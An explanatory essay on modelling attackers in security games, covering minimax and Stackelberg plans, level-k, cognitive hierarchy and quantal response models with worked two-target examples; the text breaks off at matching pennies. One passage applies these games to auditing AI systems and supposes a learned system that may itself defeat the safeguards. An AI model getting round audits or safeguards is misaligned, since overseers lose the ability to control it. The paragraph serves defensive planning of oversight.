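# Modelling an opponent who is neither indifferent nor perfectly rational: level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response, from security patrols to learned AI systems

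## The two extreme assumptions about an attacker, and the space between them

An opponent model describes how another player will choose. Anyone protecting several things with too few guards relies on one, at least tacitly, because the best place for a guard depends on where the attack will come. For a long time, people mostly used two models. In one, the threat is random, like floods or worn bearings, which occur at some rate regardless of how anyone prepares. In the other, the attacker is a flawless strategist who learns the defender's plan and picks the most damaging response. From the 1990s on, economists who study how people play games in the laboratory developed models of players between these extremes. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, a player reasons only a few steps about what others will do. In quantal response models, a player picks better options more often than worse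 ones.

### Chance and pursuit

Game theorists call a decision a game against nature when its outcome depends on chance that does not react to the decision. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) uses axioms to compare criteria for making such decisions. Luce and Raiffa (2012), in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a chapter from their 1957 book, distinguish these decisions from games between players by the source of the uncertainty. In a game between players, the uncertainty comes entirely from the other players' unknown decisions, and the theorist can reduce it by assuming that everyone knows the others' preferences and that the others will act on them. In a game against nature, the value of an act depends on which "state of nature" prevails, and nature has no preferences from which to predict that state.

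The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. With no pursuer, the fugitive takes the safe bridge. Suppose instead that a pursuer with a gun is on the far bank and can wait at only one bridge. The pursuer will expect the fugitive at the safe bridge and wait there, so the fugitive should try the rocks, but the pursuer can anticipate that too, and so on. The encyclopedia's solution is a mixed strategy, a plan that picks among actions with set probabilities. The fugitive takes the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121. The fugitive takes the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer, playing equally well, spends the most time at the safe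 one.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how treating an attacker as a natural hazard can go badly wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker understands the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. That leaves the third, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely have zero probability. Keeping the ranking secret does not fully solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so a conventional analysis spends the whole defence budget against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they learn it wouldn't and switch to A. Splitting the budget between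 the two then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 if it all goes to defending against B. The experts' probabilities were correct given what they knew, but the attacker acted on different information.

### One guard and two targets

A small example shows exactly how much the defender loses by making each assumption. A defender has one guard and two targets, A with a value of 8 and B with a value of 4. The guard stands at A with probability x and at B with probability 1 − x, and these probabilities are called the coverage of the two targets. The defender loses a target's value if it is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is attacked while guarded, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. So the defender loses 8(1 − x) on average from an attack on A and 4x from an attack on B.

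Take first an attacker who picks a target by tossing a coin. The expected loss is

½ · 8(1 − x) + ½ · 4x = 4 − 2x,

which falls steadily as x rises. The defender should set x = 1, post the guard at A for good, and lose 2 on average. Every attack on B succeeds under this plan, and the defender accepts that, because the guard would prevent less damage there.

The other extreme is an attacker who always plays a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. If the defender always guards A, this attacker always attacks B, and the defender loses 4. In general, the defender's expected loss is 8(1 − x) from an attack on A and 4x from an attack on B. The attacker will choose the target with the larger loss, so the defender should make that larger loss as small as possible. Attacking A is better for the attacker when x is below 2/3, and attacking B is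 better when x is above 2/3. The larger loss is therefore smallest at x = 2/3, where both losses equal 8/3, or about 2.67. This is the defender's minimax strategy, the strategy whose worst-case loss is smallest. Because the expected loss is the same at both targets, the defender loses 2.67 on average whatever the attacker does, even if the attacker chooses by tossing a coin.

| Coverage of A | Average loss to a random attacker | Average loss to a best responder |
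|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 |
| x = 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| x = 1/2 | 3 | 4 |

The even split in the bottom row is worse than x = 2/3 in both columns, although it might look cautious. That leaves the defender to choose between the other two rows. A defender who prepares for a strategist but meets a coin-tosser loses 0.67 more than necessary, while the opposite mistake adds 1.33 to the loss, twice as much. Other target values would change these proportions, but the two plans would still differ in the same direction. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the allocation problem for many sites. They found that a defender facing chance should concentrate resources on the priority sites where they have the highest impact, while a defender facing a strategic attacker should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

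They also found that neither solution matches the common practice of dividing protection in proportion to some measure of importance. The two-target example doesn't show the difference, because 2/3 happens to be A's share of the total value. With a third target, also worth 4, proportional coverage would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a best responder would attack A for an expected 4. Coverage of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 reduces the attacker's expected gain to 3.2 at every target.

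The attacker can likewise guarantee an average gain of 2.67, wherever the guard stands, by hitting A one time in three and B two times in three. No other mix guarantees as much. The two sides' guarantees meet at the same number because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for all finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that sophisticated players can be expected to end up at this number, the value of the game, because a player who was doing worse could switch to the strategy that guarantees it. Like the fugitive, the attacker in equilibrium goes more often to the place that looks less attractive. The coin-tosser hits A half the time instead of a third, and a permanent guard at A exploits the excess.

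### Committing first

In practice, a police force patrols day after day, and someone planning an attack can watch before acting. The Stackelberg security game adds this order of moves. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a game in which the defender commits to an allocation of limited resources, usually a randomised one, and the attacker observes it and then chooses a single target. Each target has four payoffs, one for each player if the target is covered and one for each if it is not. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

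The attacker knows the probabilities but not where the guard is on a given day. If the attacker could see the guard's position each morning, every attack would fall on the empty target, and the defender could do no better than leave the guard at A and lose 4. An attacker who knows only that the guard is at A two days in three can inflict an average loss of no more than 2.67.

Committing first is generally an advantage. Conitzer works through a game in which the leader earns 1 if both players move at once. If she commits in advance to an action she would otherwise never take, she changes the follower's best response and earns 2. If she commits to a nearly even mix of her two actions, she earns almost 2.5. This advantage disappears when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and the Stackelberg, minimax and simultaneous-move answers coincide. In the two-target case, x = 2/3 is therefore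 right for a defender facing a best responder, whether or not the attacker can observe the defender's strategy first.

In the security games in actual use, the attacker's and defender's interests are not strictly opposed, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. An attacker might, for example, count the publicity from a failed attack as a success of sorts, as An, Shieh and colleagues mention in *PROTECT*, which describes patrols for the US Coast Guard. Korzhyk and colleagues also doubt that attackers always watch, because surveillance costs money and undercover officers are hard to count. They greatly reduce this worry by showing that, for a large class of security games, the Stackelberg plan remains a best response even if the attacker never observed it. Their proof still assumes that the attacker responds optimally to whatever he knows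 or expects, which they note may be false in practice.

Perfect rationality was nonetheless the standard assumption for years. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) traces its dominance to the patrol-scheduling system at Los Angeles International Airport. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) compares its own system with other deployed systems, all of which assumed fully rational attackers. A respectable argument for the assumption is that, in a game like the two-target one, a plan that holds up against the attacker's best reply holds up against any other, so the defender doesn't need to model the attacker's psychology. But the defender gives up 0.67 whenever the attacker actually chooses a target by coin toss.

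### What a model in between has to predict

An intermediate model replaces the single predicted target with a set of probabilities. In *Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) write this as a response function that takes the coverage of every target and returns the probability that the attacker picks each one. Both extremes are special cases. The coin-tosser attacks A with probability one half at every level of coverage, while the best responder switches from certain attack on A to certain attack on B as x rises past 2/3. Other response functions lie between these two, and their shape determines whether the defender gains by moving the guard away from x = 2/3.

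In about the crudest such model, the attacker plays the best response with probability p and otherwise picks a target by coin toss. If the guard stays at A, the expected loss is 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. This is lower than the minimax loss of 2.67 as long as p is below one third. Above one third, the defender should return to x = 2/3. At p = 0.1, guarding A permanently reduces the expected loss to 2.2, which is 0.47 less than under the minimax plan. But a defender who acted on that estimate and faced an attacker who always plays the best response would lose 4. The defender only needs to know whether p is above or below one third, so the reliability of the estimate matters more than its precision.

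The crude model also does not separate failings with different causes. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested five models on ten published datasets of people playing two-player games. They distinguish "limited iterative strategic thinking", meaning too few steps of reasoning about the other player, from "cost-proportional errors", meaning mistakes that people make more often when they lose less by them. The two appear to be independent, and the model that combined them gave the best predictions of choices not used to fit the models.

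In the two-target case, an attacker who reasons too few steps ahead might see that A is worth twice as much as B, assume the guard is equally likely to be at either, and attack A. This attacker makes the same mistake every time, so a defender who always guards A loses nothing. A noisy attacker calculates the value of each attack correctly but doesn't always choose the better one. With coverage of 0.7 at A, attacking A is worth 2.4 and attacking B is worth 2.8. A is worse by only 0.4, so choosing it should be a common mistake. Keeping the guard at A permanently, which is ideal against the first attacker, changes the values to 0 and 4, and few noisy attackers will then choose A.

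An attacker who has watched the guard long enough to know the coverage x can choose a target by arithmetic, without a theory of how defenders think, but may still make mistakes in the arithmetic. Shallow reasoning leads to bad choices when the attacker has to guess the coverage or ignores the surveillance. A strict Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker knows the coverage and uses it, so the main failing left to model is noise in the attacker's choice.

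All of this work began with human attackers. Kim and colleagues now propose using the same games to decide where to spend scarce effort in auditing AI systems. The adversary may be a malicious person or may stand for nature, in the form of worst-case failures. The second reading treats chance failures as if someone who had seen the defender's plan had chosen them. This is safe but, as with the coin-tosser, can waste effort. Kim and colleagues note that security games assume a very strong adversary and that weaker, more realistic ones deserve study. Their adversary, though, is mostly a person or an institution, and the harder case is a learned system that may itself defeat the safeguards. Such a system may be too incompetent to find the best reply, too incoherent to pursue any one goal from one situation to the next, or neither, and the defender has to place the guard without knowing which.

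## Modelling an attacker who reasons only a few steps: level-k and cognitive hierarchy

A level-k model classifies players by how many steps they reason about each other's choices. A level-0 player ignores the other side and chooses without any strategy, usually at random. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 optimises perfectly, but on the mistaken belief that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do.

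Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson tested a model of this kind in 1994 on ten games in which each player had three options. According to the summary in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), roughly a quarter of the players were at level 1, half were at level 2, and the remaining quarter chose the Nash equilibrium, in which every player's choice is a best response to everyone else's. Almost nobody played at random. In a 1995 follow-up with twelve games, Stahl and Wilson added a "worldly" type, who knows that the other types exist but thinks nobody else knows this. They again found little sign of level 0, which seems to exist mainly as level-1 players' guess about what other people will do.

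### Guessing two-thirds of the average

A number game shows the levels most clearly. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone picked 100, two-thirds of the average would be 66.7, so picking anything higher makes no sense. If all the players see this, picking anything above 44.4 makes no sense either, and the argument repeats until only 0 is left, which is the Nash equilibrium.

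Level-k players get only part of the way to the equilibrium of zero. A level-1 player expects random choices, which average 50, and picks two-thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player expects 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which first falls below 1 at level 10.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play a guessing game for four rounds, with 20 marks (about $13) for the winner of each round. The target was two-thirds of the average guess in four groups, half the average in three and four-thirds in three. In the first round, nobody in the half and two-thirds groups chose 0, and only 6% chose a number below 10. The average guess in the two-thirds groups was 36.7. In both the half and two-thirds groups, almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, few fell between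 those two numbers, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. A player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. The best guess in the two-thirds groups was about 25, which Nagel counts as level 2.

Guesses then fell from round to round. By the fourth round, the median in the two-thirds groups had dropped from around 30 to between 3 and 10. Nagel found little evidence that players were learning to think further ahead. When each round's guesses are measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth stays at two steps throughout. A simpler rule explained most of the changes: players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. An attacker who improves over repeated attempts may likewise be learning from results without reasoning any further ahead.

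### A mixture of lower levels

Plain level-k has an awkward feature, which is that deeper thinkers have worse beliefs. A level-5 player expects everyone else to be at level 4, although hardly anyone gets that far. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player respond to a mixture of all the lower levels instead. They assume that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

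f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Under this formula, the ratio of each level's share to that of the level below is τ/k, which shrinks as k rises. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory, since each extra step requires all the earlier calculations plus another one.

A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups at lower levels but doesn't realise that anyone else reasons as far or further. The player's beliefs are the shares f(0) to f(k−1), each divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

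With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. In the guessing game, level 0 still averages 50 and level 1 still picks 33.3. A level-2 player sees only those two groups, whose shares of 0.223 and 0.335 become 0.4 and 0.6 after the division. The expected average is

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40,

and two-thirds of that is 26.7, compared with 22.2 in plain level-k. The same calculation gives 23.9 for level 3 and 22.8 for level 4. The guesses bunch together in the twenties, because even a deep thinker expects some people to choose at random. The model's average for the whole population is about 33.5, not far from the 36.7 that Nagel observed.

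Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 60 games of other kinds. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. The researchers suggest 1.5 as a default for a new game. In the guessing game, the estimate depends heavily on who is playing. It was about 1 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for 80-year-olds, 3 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists.

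The model also fails in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose the equilibrium option even though no number of thinking steps leads there from a random level 0. The best-fitting τ in those games was zero, which means the model treats everyone as choosing at random.

### The two targets again

In the two-target example, where A is worth 8 and B is worth 4, suppose the attacker hasn't watched the guard and has to guess which target is guarded. Against a random level-0 attacker, the defender guards A. An attacker who anticipates this hits B, a defender who anticipates that guards B, and an attacker who anticipates that hits A. The next defender guards A again, and the cycle repeats.

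That chain begins with a random attacker and produces the attackers at even levels. A second chain begins with a random defender, whom a level-1 attacker exploits by going for A, and it produces the odd levels. Together they give this pattern:

| Attacker's level | Where the attacker expects the guard | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | A or B by coin toss |
| 1 | A or B, equally likely | A |
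| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | A | B |
| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | B | A |
| 6 | A | B |

An attack on A could come from level 0, 1, 4 or 5, and an attack on B from level 0, 2, 3 or 6. In the guessing game, a single guess gives a fair idea of how far someone thought, because each level has its own number. With two targets there are only two possible observations, so a level-1 attacker and a very deep one can do the same thing. Seeing the same attacker hit A ten times under the same conditions doesn't help either. To tell the levels apart, an analyst needs to see choices in situations where the levels lead to different actions.

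A defender who misjudges the attacker's depth by one step loses more than the minimax plan, which loses 2.67 on average against either level. A defender who expects level 1 guards A and loses 4 if the attacker is at level 2. A defender who expects level 2 guards B and loses 8 if the attacker is at level 1.

The cognitive hierarchy stops the cycle, at least for τ = 1.5. A level-2 attacker thinks that 40% of defenders place the guard at random and 60% guard A, so A has a coverage of 0.8. Attacking A is then worth 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and attacking B is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so this attacker chooses B. All higher-level attackers also choose B, because every defender above level 0 guards A. These defenders stay with A because they still expect enough attacks on it from the bottom two levels. Guarding A is better whenever the chance of an attack on A is more than one third. Here that chance is about 45%,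 which comes from half of the level-0 attackers and all of the level-1 attackers.

A defender who accepts this model and leaves the guard at A loses 4 × 0.55, or about 2.2, which is 0.45 less than under the minimax plan. But if the attacker finds out where the guard is, the loss is 4.

Data from Camerer and colleagues help in judging whether such a gain is realistic. They include 22 games whose equilibrium, like that of the two-target game, is a mixed strategy. In these games, the cognitive hierarchy predicted choices only a little better than the equilibrium did. Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much a player would have earned by best responding to each theory's forecast, after fitting the hierarchy to other sets of games. Relative to what the subjects actually earned, best responding to the hierarchy's forecast captured 35% of the largest possible gain, while best responding to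 the equilibrium forecast lost 4%. So a small improvement in prediction can raise earnings by a fair amount for someone who acts on it. However, the subjects could not watch their opponents before choosing, as many real attackers can.

### Choosing level 0

All of these predictions depend on what level 0 does. Suppose the level-0 attacker usually goes for B, perhaps because it is next to the road. If this attacker chooses A less than one third of the time, the level-1 defender guards B instead of A, and the level-2 attacker hits A instead of B. Every later step in that chain also reverses, even though the payoffs and each player's depth of reasoning are unchanged.

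Modellers usually let level 0 pick every option with equal probability, which Camerer and colleagues call a "placeholder assumption". This helps statistically because every action then has some chance of occurring, so a single odd choice can't reduce the likelihood of the whole dataset to zero. It also gives level 1 a natural interpretation as a player who has no idea what the others will do and treats all their options as equally likely.

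But in many settings, some options stand out. Georganas and colleagues describe work by Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri on hide-and-seek games, where one player hides something in one of several labelled places and the other looks for it. A level-k model fitted the choices well, and the assumption that level 0 favours the conspicuous places seemed important to the fit. Hide-and-seek resembles a defender's problem more closely than guessing numbers does. A famous building or a busy terminal may attract a careless attacker for reasons other than its value.

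Nagel's experiment shows how to test where players' reasoning starts. When the target is half the average, it is hard to tell whether people start from 50 or from 100, because one step down from 100 is 50. A target of four-thirds of the average separates the two. A player who starts from 100 can't go any higher and should choose 100 at every level, while a player who starts from 50 should choose 66.7 at level 1. The median first guess in this version was 66.

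If an analyst can choose level 0 after seeing the data, the model no longer makes testable predictions. Georganas and colleagues point out that setting level 0 equal to the observed choices gives a perfect fit in any game. Georganas also found that, in auctions with resale, level-k predicts the same behaviour as Nash equilibrium if level 0 bids truthfully, so the model's success there depended on assuming that level 0 bids at random.

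An analyst should therefore fix level 0 beforehand, using evidence from outside the data the model has to explain. Attacks from before guards were introduced would be a good source, since those attackers had no defence to think about. Where no such record exists, it is worth trying two or three plausible versions of level 0. In the two-target example, the level-1 defender guards A whether the level-0 attacker chooses at random or always goes for the more valuable target, but the defender's choice changes if the attacker prefers the target by the road.

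### Levels in adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis is a way of advising one side in a conflict. The analyst puts probabilities on whatever is unknown about the opponent, such as goals, resources and way of reasoning, and solves the opponent's decision problem for each possibility. This gives a probability for each action the opponent might take, and the analyst picks the defence with the best expected result. Unlike equilibrium analysis, it doesn't require both sides to have correct beliefs about each other.

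To predict the attacker, the analyst needs the attacker's beliefs about the defender, which include beliefs about the defender's beliefs about the attacker, and so on. Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, use level-k to end this regress at level 0. The analyst has to supply only a description of level 0 and a judgement of how deeply the attacker thinks. Rothschild and colleagues describe the demands on computation and expert judgement as modest.

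In their illustration, a defender takes countermeasures that the attacker may or may not discover before deciding whether and how to attack. This lies between the Stackelberg game, where the attacker always observes the defender's plan, and the table above, where the attacker can only guess. To see the difference this makes in the two-target example, suppose the attacker learns where the guard is with probability r and otherwise acts according to its level.

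Against a level-1 attacker, a defender who guards A loses 4r on average, where r is the chance of discovery, because the attacker goes to B only after finding out where the guard is. A defender who guards B always loses 8, so guarding A is better whatever r is. A level-2 attacker expects the guard at A, so a defender who keeps the guard there loses 4. A defender who moves the guard to B loses nothing if the move stays secret and 8 if the attacker discovers it, which is 8r on average. Moving the guard is therefore better only if r is less than one half. A defender who plans to think one step ahead of the attacker needs to know both how many steps the attacker reasons and how likely the plan is to stay secret.

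The analyst can also assign probabilities to several levels instead of assuming one. A companion paper, *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis*, covers cases where there is no basis for assigning probabilities. It combines level-k with robust optimisation, which plans for the worst case within set bounds.

### Whether people have a fixed depth

It would be useful to a defender if depth of reasoning were a stable personal trait, because an intelligence service could then estimate a group's level from its past operations and plan for the next one. To test whether depth is stable, Georganas and colleagues had 116 students play four "undercutting" games, designed so that levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose a different number, and six two-person guessing games. They then checked how often the same person showed the same level in two different games.

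Within the undercutting games, players' levels matched 58% of the time, compared with 26% expected by chance. Within the guessing games, they matched 35% of the time, compared with 31% by chance. Between the two families, they matched 27% of the time, slightly below the 29% expected by chance. Georganas and colleagues also report in the published abstract that estimating a higher level for Ann than for Bob in one family "does not predict their ranking in the other". Tests of general intelligence, short-term memory and the ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes mostly failed to predict players' levels.

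One could object that guessing games are a poor place to measure levels. In the earlier study from which Georganas and colleagues took these games, 49% of choices exactly matched some level's prediction, compared with only 14% in their own. The earlier subjects had received longer instructions and had to pass a test on working out best responses. This might have made the measurements cleaner, but it might also have taught people to think in levels, which would make the earlier result weaker evidence about an attacker whom nobody has trained.

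In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) found that people's depth of reasoning was inconsistent even between nearly identical games. They changed one player's payoffs at a time. In three of their five classes of games, a level-1 player should react to changes in his own payoffs and ignore changes in the other player's, while a level-2 player should do the opposite. They report in an earlier version that only about 20% of subjects clearly followed either pattern within a given class, and virtually none kept to the same level across all three. Their statistical model, which allows for noisy choices, assigned 89% of people to types that switch between levels.

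Part of the problem is that the word "level" is ambiguous. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) points out that it can mean either how deeply a player reasons or a restriction on what the player believes. A chess master who takes the opponent for a beginner may stop at level 1 because going further seems unnecessary. Likewise, an attacker who goes for A may be able to reason five steps but think that the defender places guards at random. If the defender then starts to look more competent, the same attacker may reason more deeply.

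Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model how many steps ahead a player reasons. Their players act as if they weighed the effort of another step of thinking, which depends on their ability, against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. The model separates a player's own depth of reasoning from the player's beliefs about how far the opponent can reason. Their experiment varied the payoffs and what people believed about their opponents, and the results supported the model.

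On this account, levels can change from game to game and still be predictable. Cooper and colleagues partly agree, since people in their experiment were more likely to choose a higher level when it paid better. But they conclude in the published version of their paper that neither changing incentives nor changing beliefs about others can easily explain the inconsistency. Some of the variation seems to be random, as it is in many other choices people make.

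The best reply in favour of level-k is that a defender often doesn't need to know any individual's level. Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four classes of games and predicted the overall pattern of choices in the fifth quite well, even though individual players were inconsistent. Camerer and colleagues likewise lost only a little accuracy when they predicted each set of games from the others. A ranger service that faces hundreds of poachers can work with the overall pattern, but only if it is stable, and it isn't always. In the guessing games that Georganas and colleagues used, the share of players at level 0 was under 1% in one game and 43% in another.

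A defender facing one organised group is in a weaker position. The overall distribution can still serve as a first guess, but the defender may learn little from the group's previous attacks about how deeply it will reason in a new situation. The group also has far more at stake than a student playing for 20 marks. In one guessing game, Camerer and colleagues found that τ was about twice as high when they paid four times as much. A much smaller increase would change the best defence in the two-target example, where guarding A is better than guarding B only while τ is below about 2.02. A quarter of the laboratory estimates were 2.21 or higher.

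## Modelling an attacker who chooses with noise: quantal response and its equilibrium

Level-k attackers calculate perfectly from a wrong idea of what the defender will do. In quantal response models, the attacker knows what to expect but doesn't always pick the best option. The idea comes from early psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Their answers became more random as the difference got smaller. The economic models replace brightness and loudness with expected payoffs, as *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) explains.

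### From random errors to a formula

Suppose attacking target i has an expected payoff of U_i. The attacker perceives this payoff as U_i + ε_i/λ, where ε_i is a random error, and picks the target with the highest perceived payoff. The errors for different targets are independent and come from the same distribution. Without that assumption, errors could favour a bad target often enough to produce almost any pattern of choices. The number λ is the precision, and the larger it is, the less the errors affect the choice.

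With two targets, the attacker picks the first if ε_2 − ε_1 is less than λ(U_1 − U_2). The probability of this choice depends on the distribution of the errors. Normally distributed errors give the probit model. Most researchers instead use the extreme value distribution, in which an error falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), because it leads to a much simpler formula.

To derive it, multiply each perceived payoff by λ, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and define T_i = exp(−λU_i − ε_i). The target with the highest perceived payoff is then the one with the smallest T_i. When ε_i follows the extreme value distribution, T_i behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that can go off at any moment, at an average rate of exp(λU_i). If several such alarms are running, the chance that a particular one rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probability of attacking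 target i is therefore

P(i) = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j).

This is the logit rule. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often interpret its errors as influences on the choice that the observer can't see than as blunders. *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that noisy play is equivalent to play in a game where each player's payoffs have a random part that only that player knows. An attacker who prefers target B because it is closer to home may be choosing perfectly, but the choice looks like noise to a defender who doesn't know the reason. A low λ can therefore result as much from what the defender doesn't know about the attacker's preferences as from the attacker's mistakes.

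### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Dividing the formula for one target by the formula for another gives

P(i) / P(j) = exp(λ(U_i − U_j)).

For a given λ, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two targets depends only on the difference between their payoffs. At λ = 0 the ratio is always 1, so the attacker chooses uniformly at random. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of choosing any target worse than the best goes to 0, so the attacker becomes a best responder. In between, mistakes that lose the attacker more payoff are less likely.

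In the two-target example, attacking A instead of B lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 0.4 when the guard is at A 70% of the time, and by 4 when the guard is always at A.

| Precision λ | Chance of attacking A when the mistake costs 0.4 | Chance of attacking A when the mistake costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 12% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.03% |

An attacker with a λ of 2 makes the minor mistake almost a third of the time but the serious one only about once in 3,000 attacks. An attacker who instead chose by coin toss in a fixed share of attacks would make both mistakes equally often.

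At λ = 0.5, 88% of attacks therefore go to B if the guard always stays at A, and the defender loses 3.52 on average, compared with 2.67 under the minimax plan. Keeping the guard at A beats that plan only if λ is below about 0.17.

The value of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so a λ of 2 for payoffs in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.02 for the same payoffs in cents. This makes it risky to carry an estimate over from small stakes to large ones. Goeree and colleagues discuss the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass, which doubles the pot. Under the logit rule, players should choose the better-paying option much more reliably as the pot grows. But in a four-stage version, a quarter of the players who reached the last stage passed,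 which earned them $1.60, when taking would have earned them $3.20. For this game, Goeree and colleagues use a rule based on the ratio of payoffs instead of the difference. That rule works only with positive payoffs, so it is hard to apply to an attacker who risks a negative payoff such as prison.

### When only the attacker errs

In a security game, the defender usually has time and computers, so modellers assume that only the attacker makes mistakes. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of planning against such an attacker. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to the mixed strategy that gives the best result once the attacker has seen it and responded with noise. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, the defender's strategy only has to be a best response to what the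 attacker is already doing.

When one side's gain is the other's loss, the two approaches lead to the same result against a perfectly rational attacker but not against a noisy one, as the two-target example shows. A defender playing a best response mixes between A and B only if the attacker hits A exactly one third of the time. At λ = 0.5, this happens when the coverage of A is about 0.78. The defender then loses 2.67, the same as under the minimax plan, and gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes.

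A defender who commits to a coverage of 0.72 loses slightly less, about 2.61. The attacker then hits A 42% of the time. A defender who treated the attacker's choices as fixed would guard A even more, overlooking that the extra coverage would drive some of those attacks to B. Milec and colleagues prove that, in some games, the quantal Nash strategy does worse against a noisy attacker than the ordinary Nash strategy, which ignores the noise.

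A noisy attacker is less dangerous than a perfect one when the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, because the minimax plan limits the loss against any attacker. When their interests differ, a noisy attacker can be more dangerous. Suppose a third target is worth almost nothing to the attacker but a great deal to the defender. A perfect attacker would never go there, but a noisy one sometimes would. *Beyond Best Response* calculates how well a defender can do at each level of λ. The defender does well when the attacker is almost random, does worst at a moderate level of noise, where λ is about 0.5, and then does better again as λ rises and the result approaches the one against a perfect attacker.

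### When both sides err

In most laboratory games, neither player commits first and both can make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed the quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, for such cases. In a QRE, every player chooses with noise and has correct beliefs about how the others choose, including how often they make mistakes.

In the two-target game, let x be the probability that the guard is at A and a the probability that the attacker goes there. If both players have the same λ, a QRE has to satisfy two equations:

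a = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(8 − 12x)))

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(12a − 4)))

The term 8 − 12x is how much more the attacker expects from A than from B, and 12a − 4 is how much more the defender saves by guarding A than by guarding B. Each player's probability depends on the other's, so both equations must hold at once. Mathematicians call a solution a fixed point because putting the two probabilities into the right-hand sides gives the same two probabilities.

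At λ = 0.5, the solution is x ≈ 0.69 and a ≈ 0.47. With this coverage, A is worth about 2.49 to the attacker and B about 2.76. The difference is small, so the attacker chooses A 47% of the time. Guarding A saves the defender about 1.59 more than guarding B, so the defender guards A 69% of the time. Without noise, in the Nash equilibrium, the defender guards A almost as often, two thirds of the time, but the attacker chooses A, the more valuable target, only one third of the time.

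McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a QRE exists and that, as the errors in the logit version go to zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, object that people who make mistakes are unlikely to solve equations that even mathematicians can only solve numerically. They quote a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E."

Supporters of QRE can reply that players don't need to solve for the equilibrium if they can learn from experience. Players who repeatedly meet similar opponents adjust their expectations until nothing surprises them, and their beliefs are then correct. Goeree and colleagues accept that this doesn't apply to a new situation, where players can only guess what others will do. The objection matters less in a strict Stackelberg game, where the attacker already knows the coverage.

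### Matching pennies

The best-known evidence for noisy choice comes from matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row does better if the result is Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and Column does better otherwise. An attacker and a defender face a similar problem, since one wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match.

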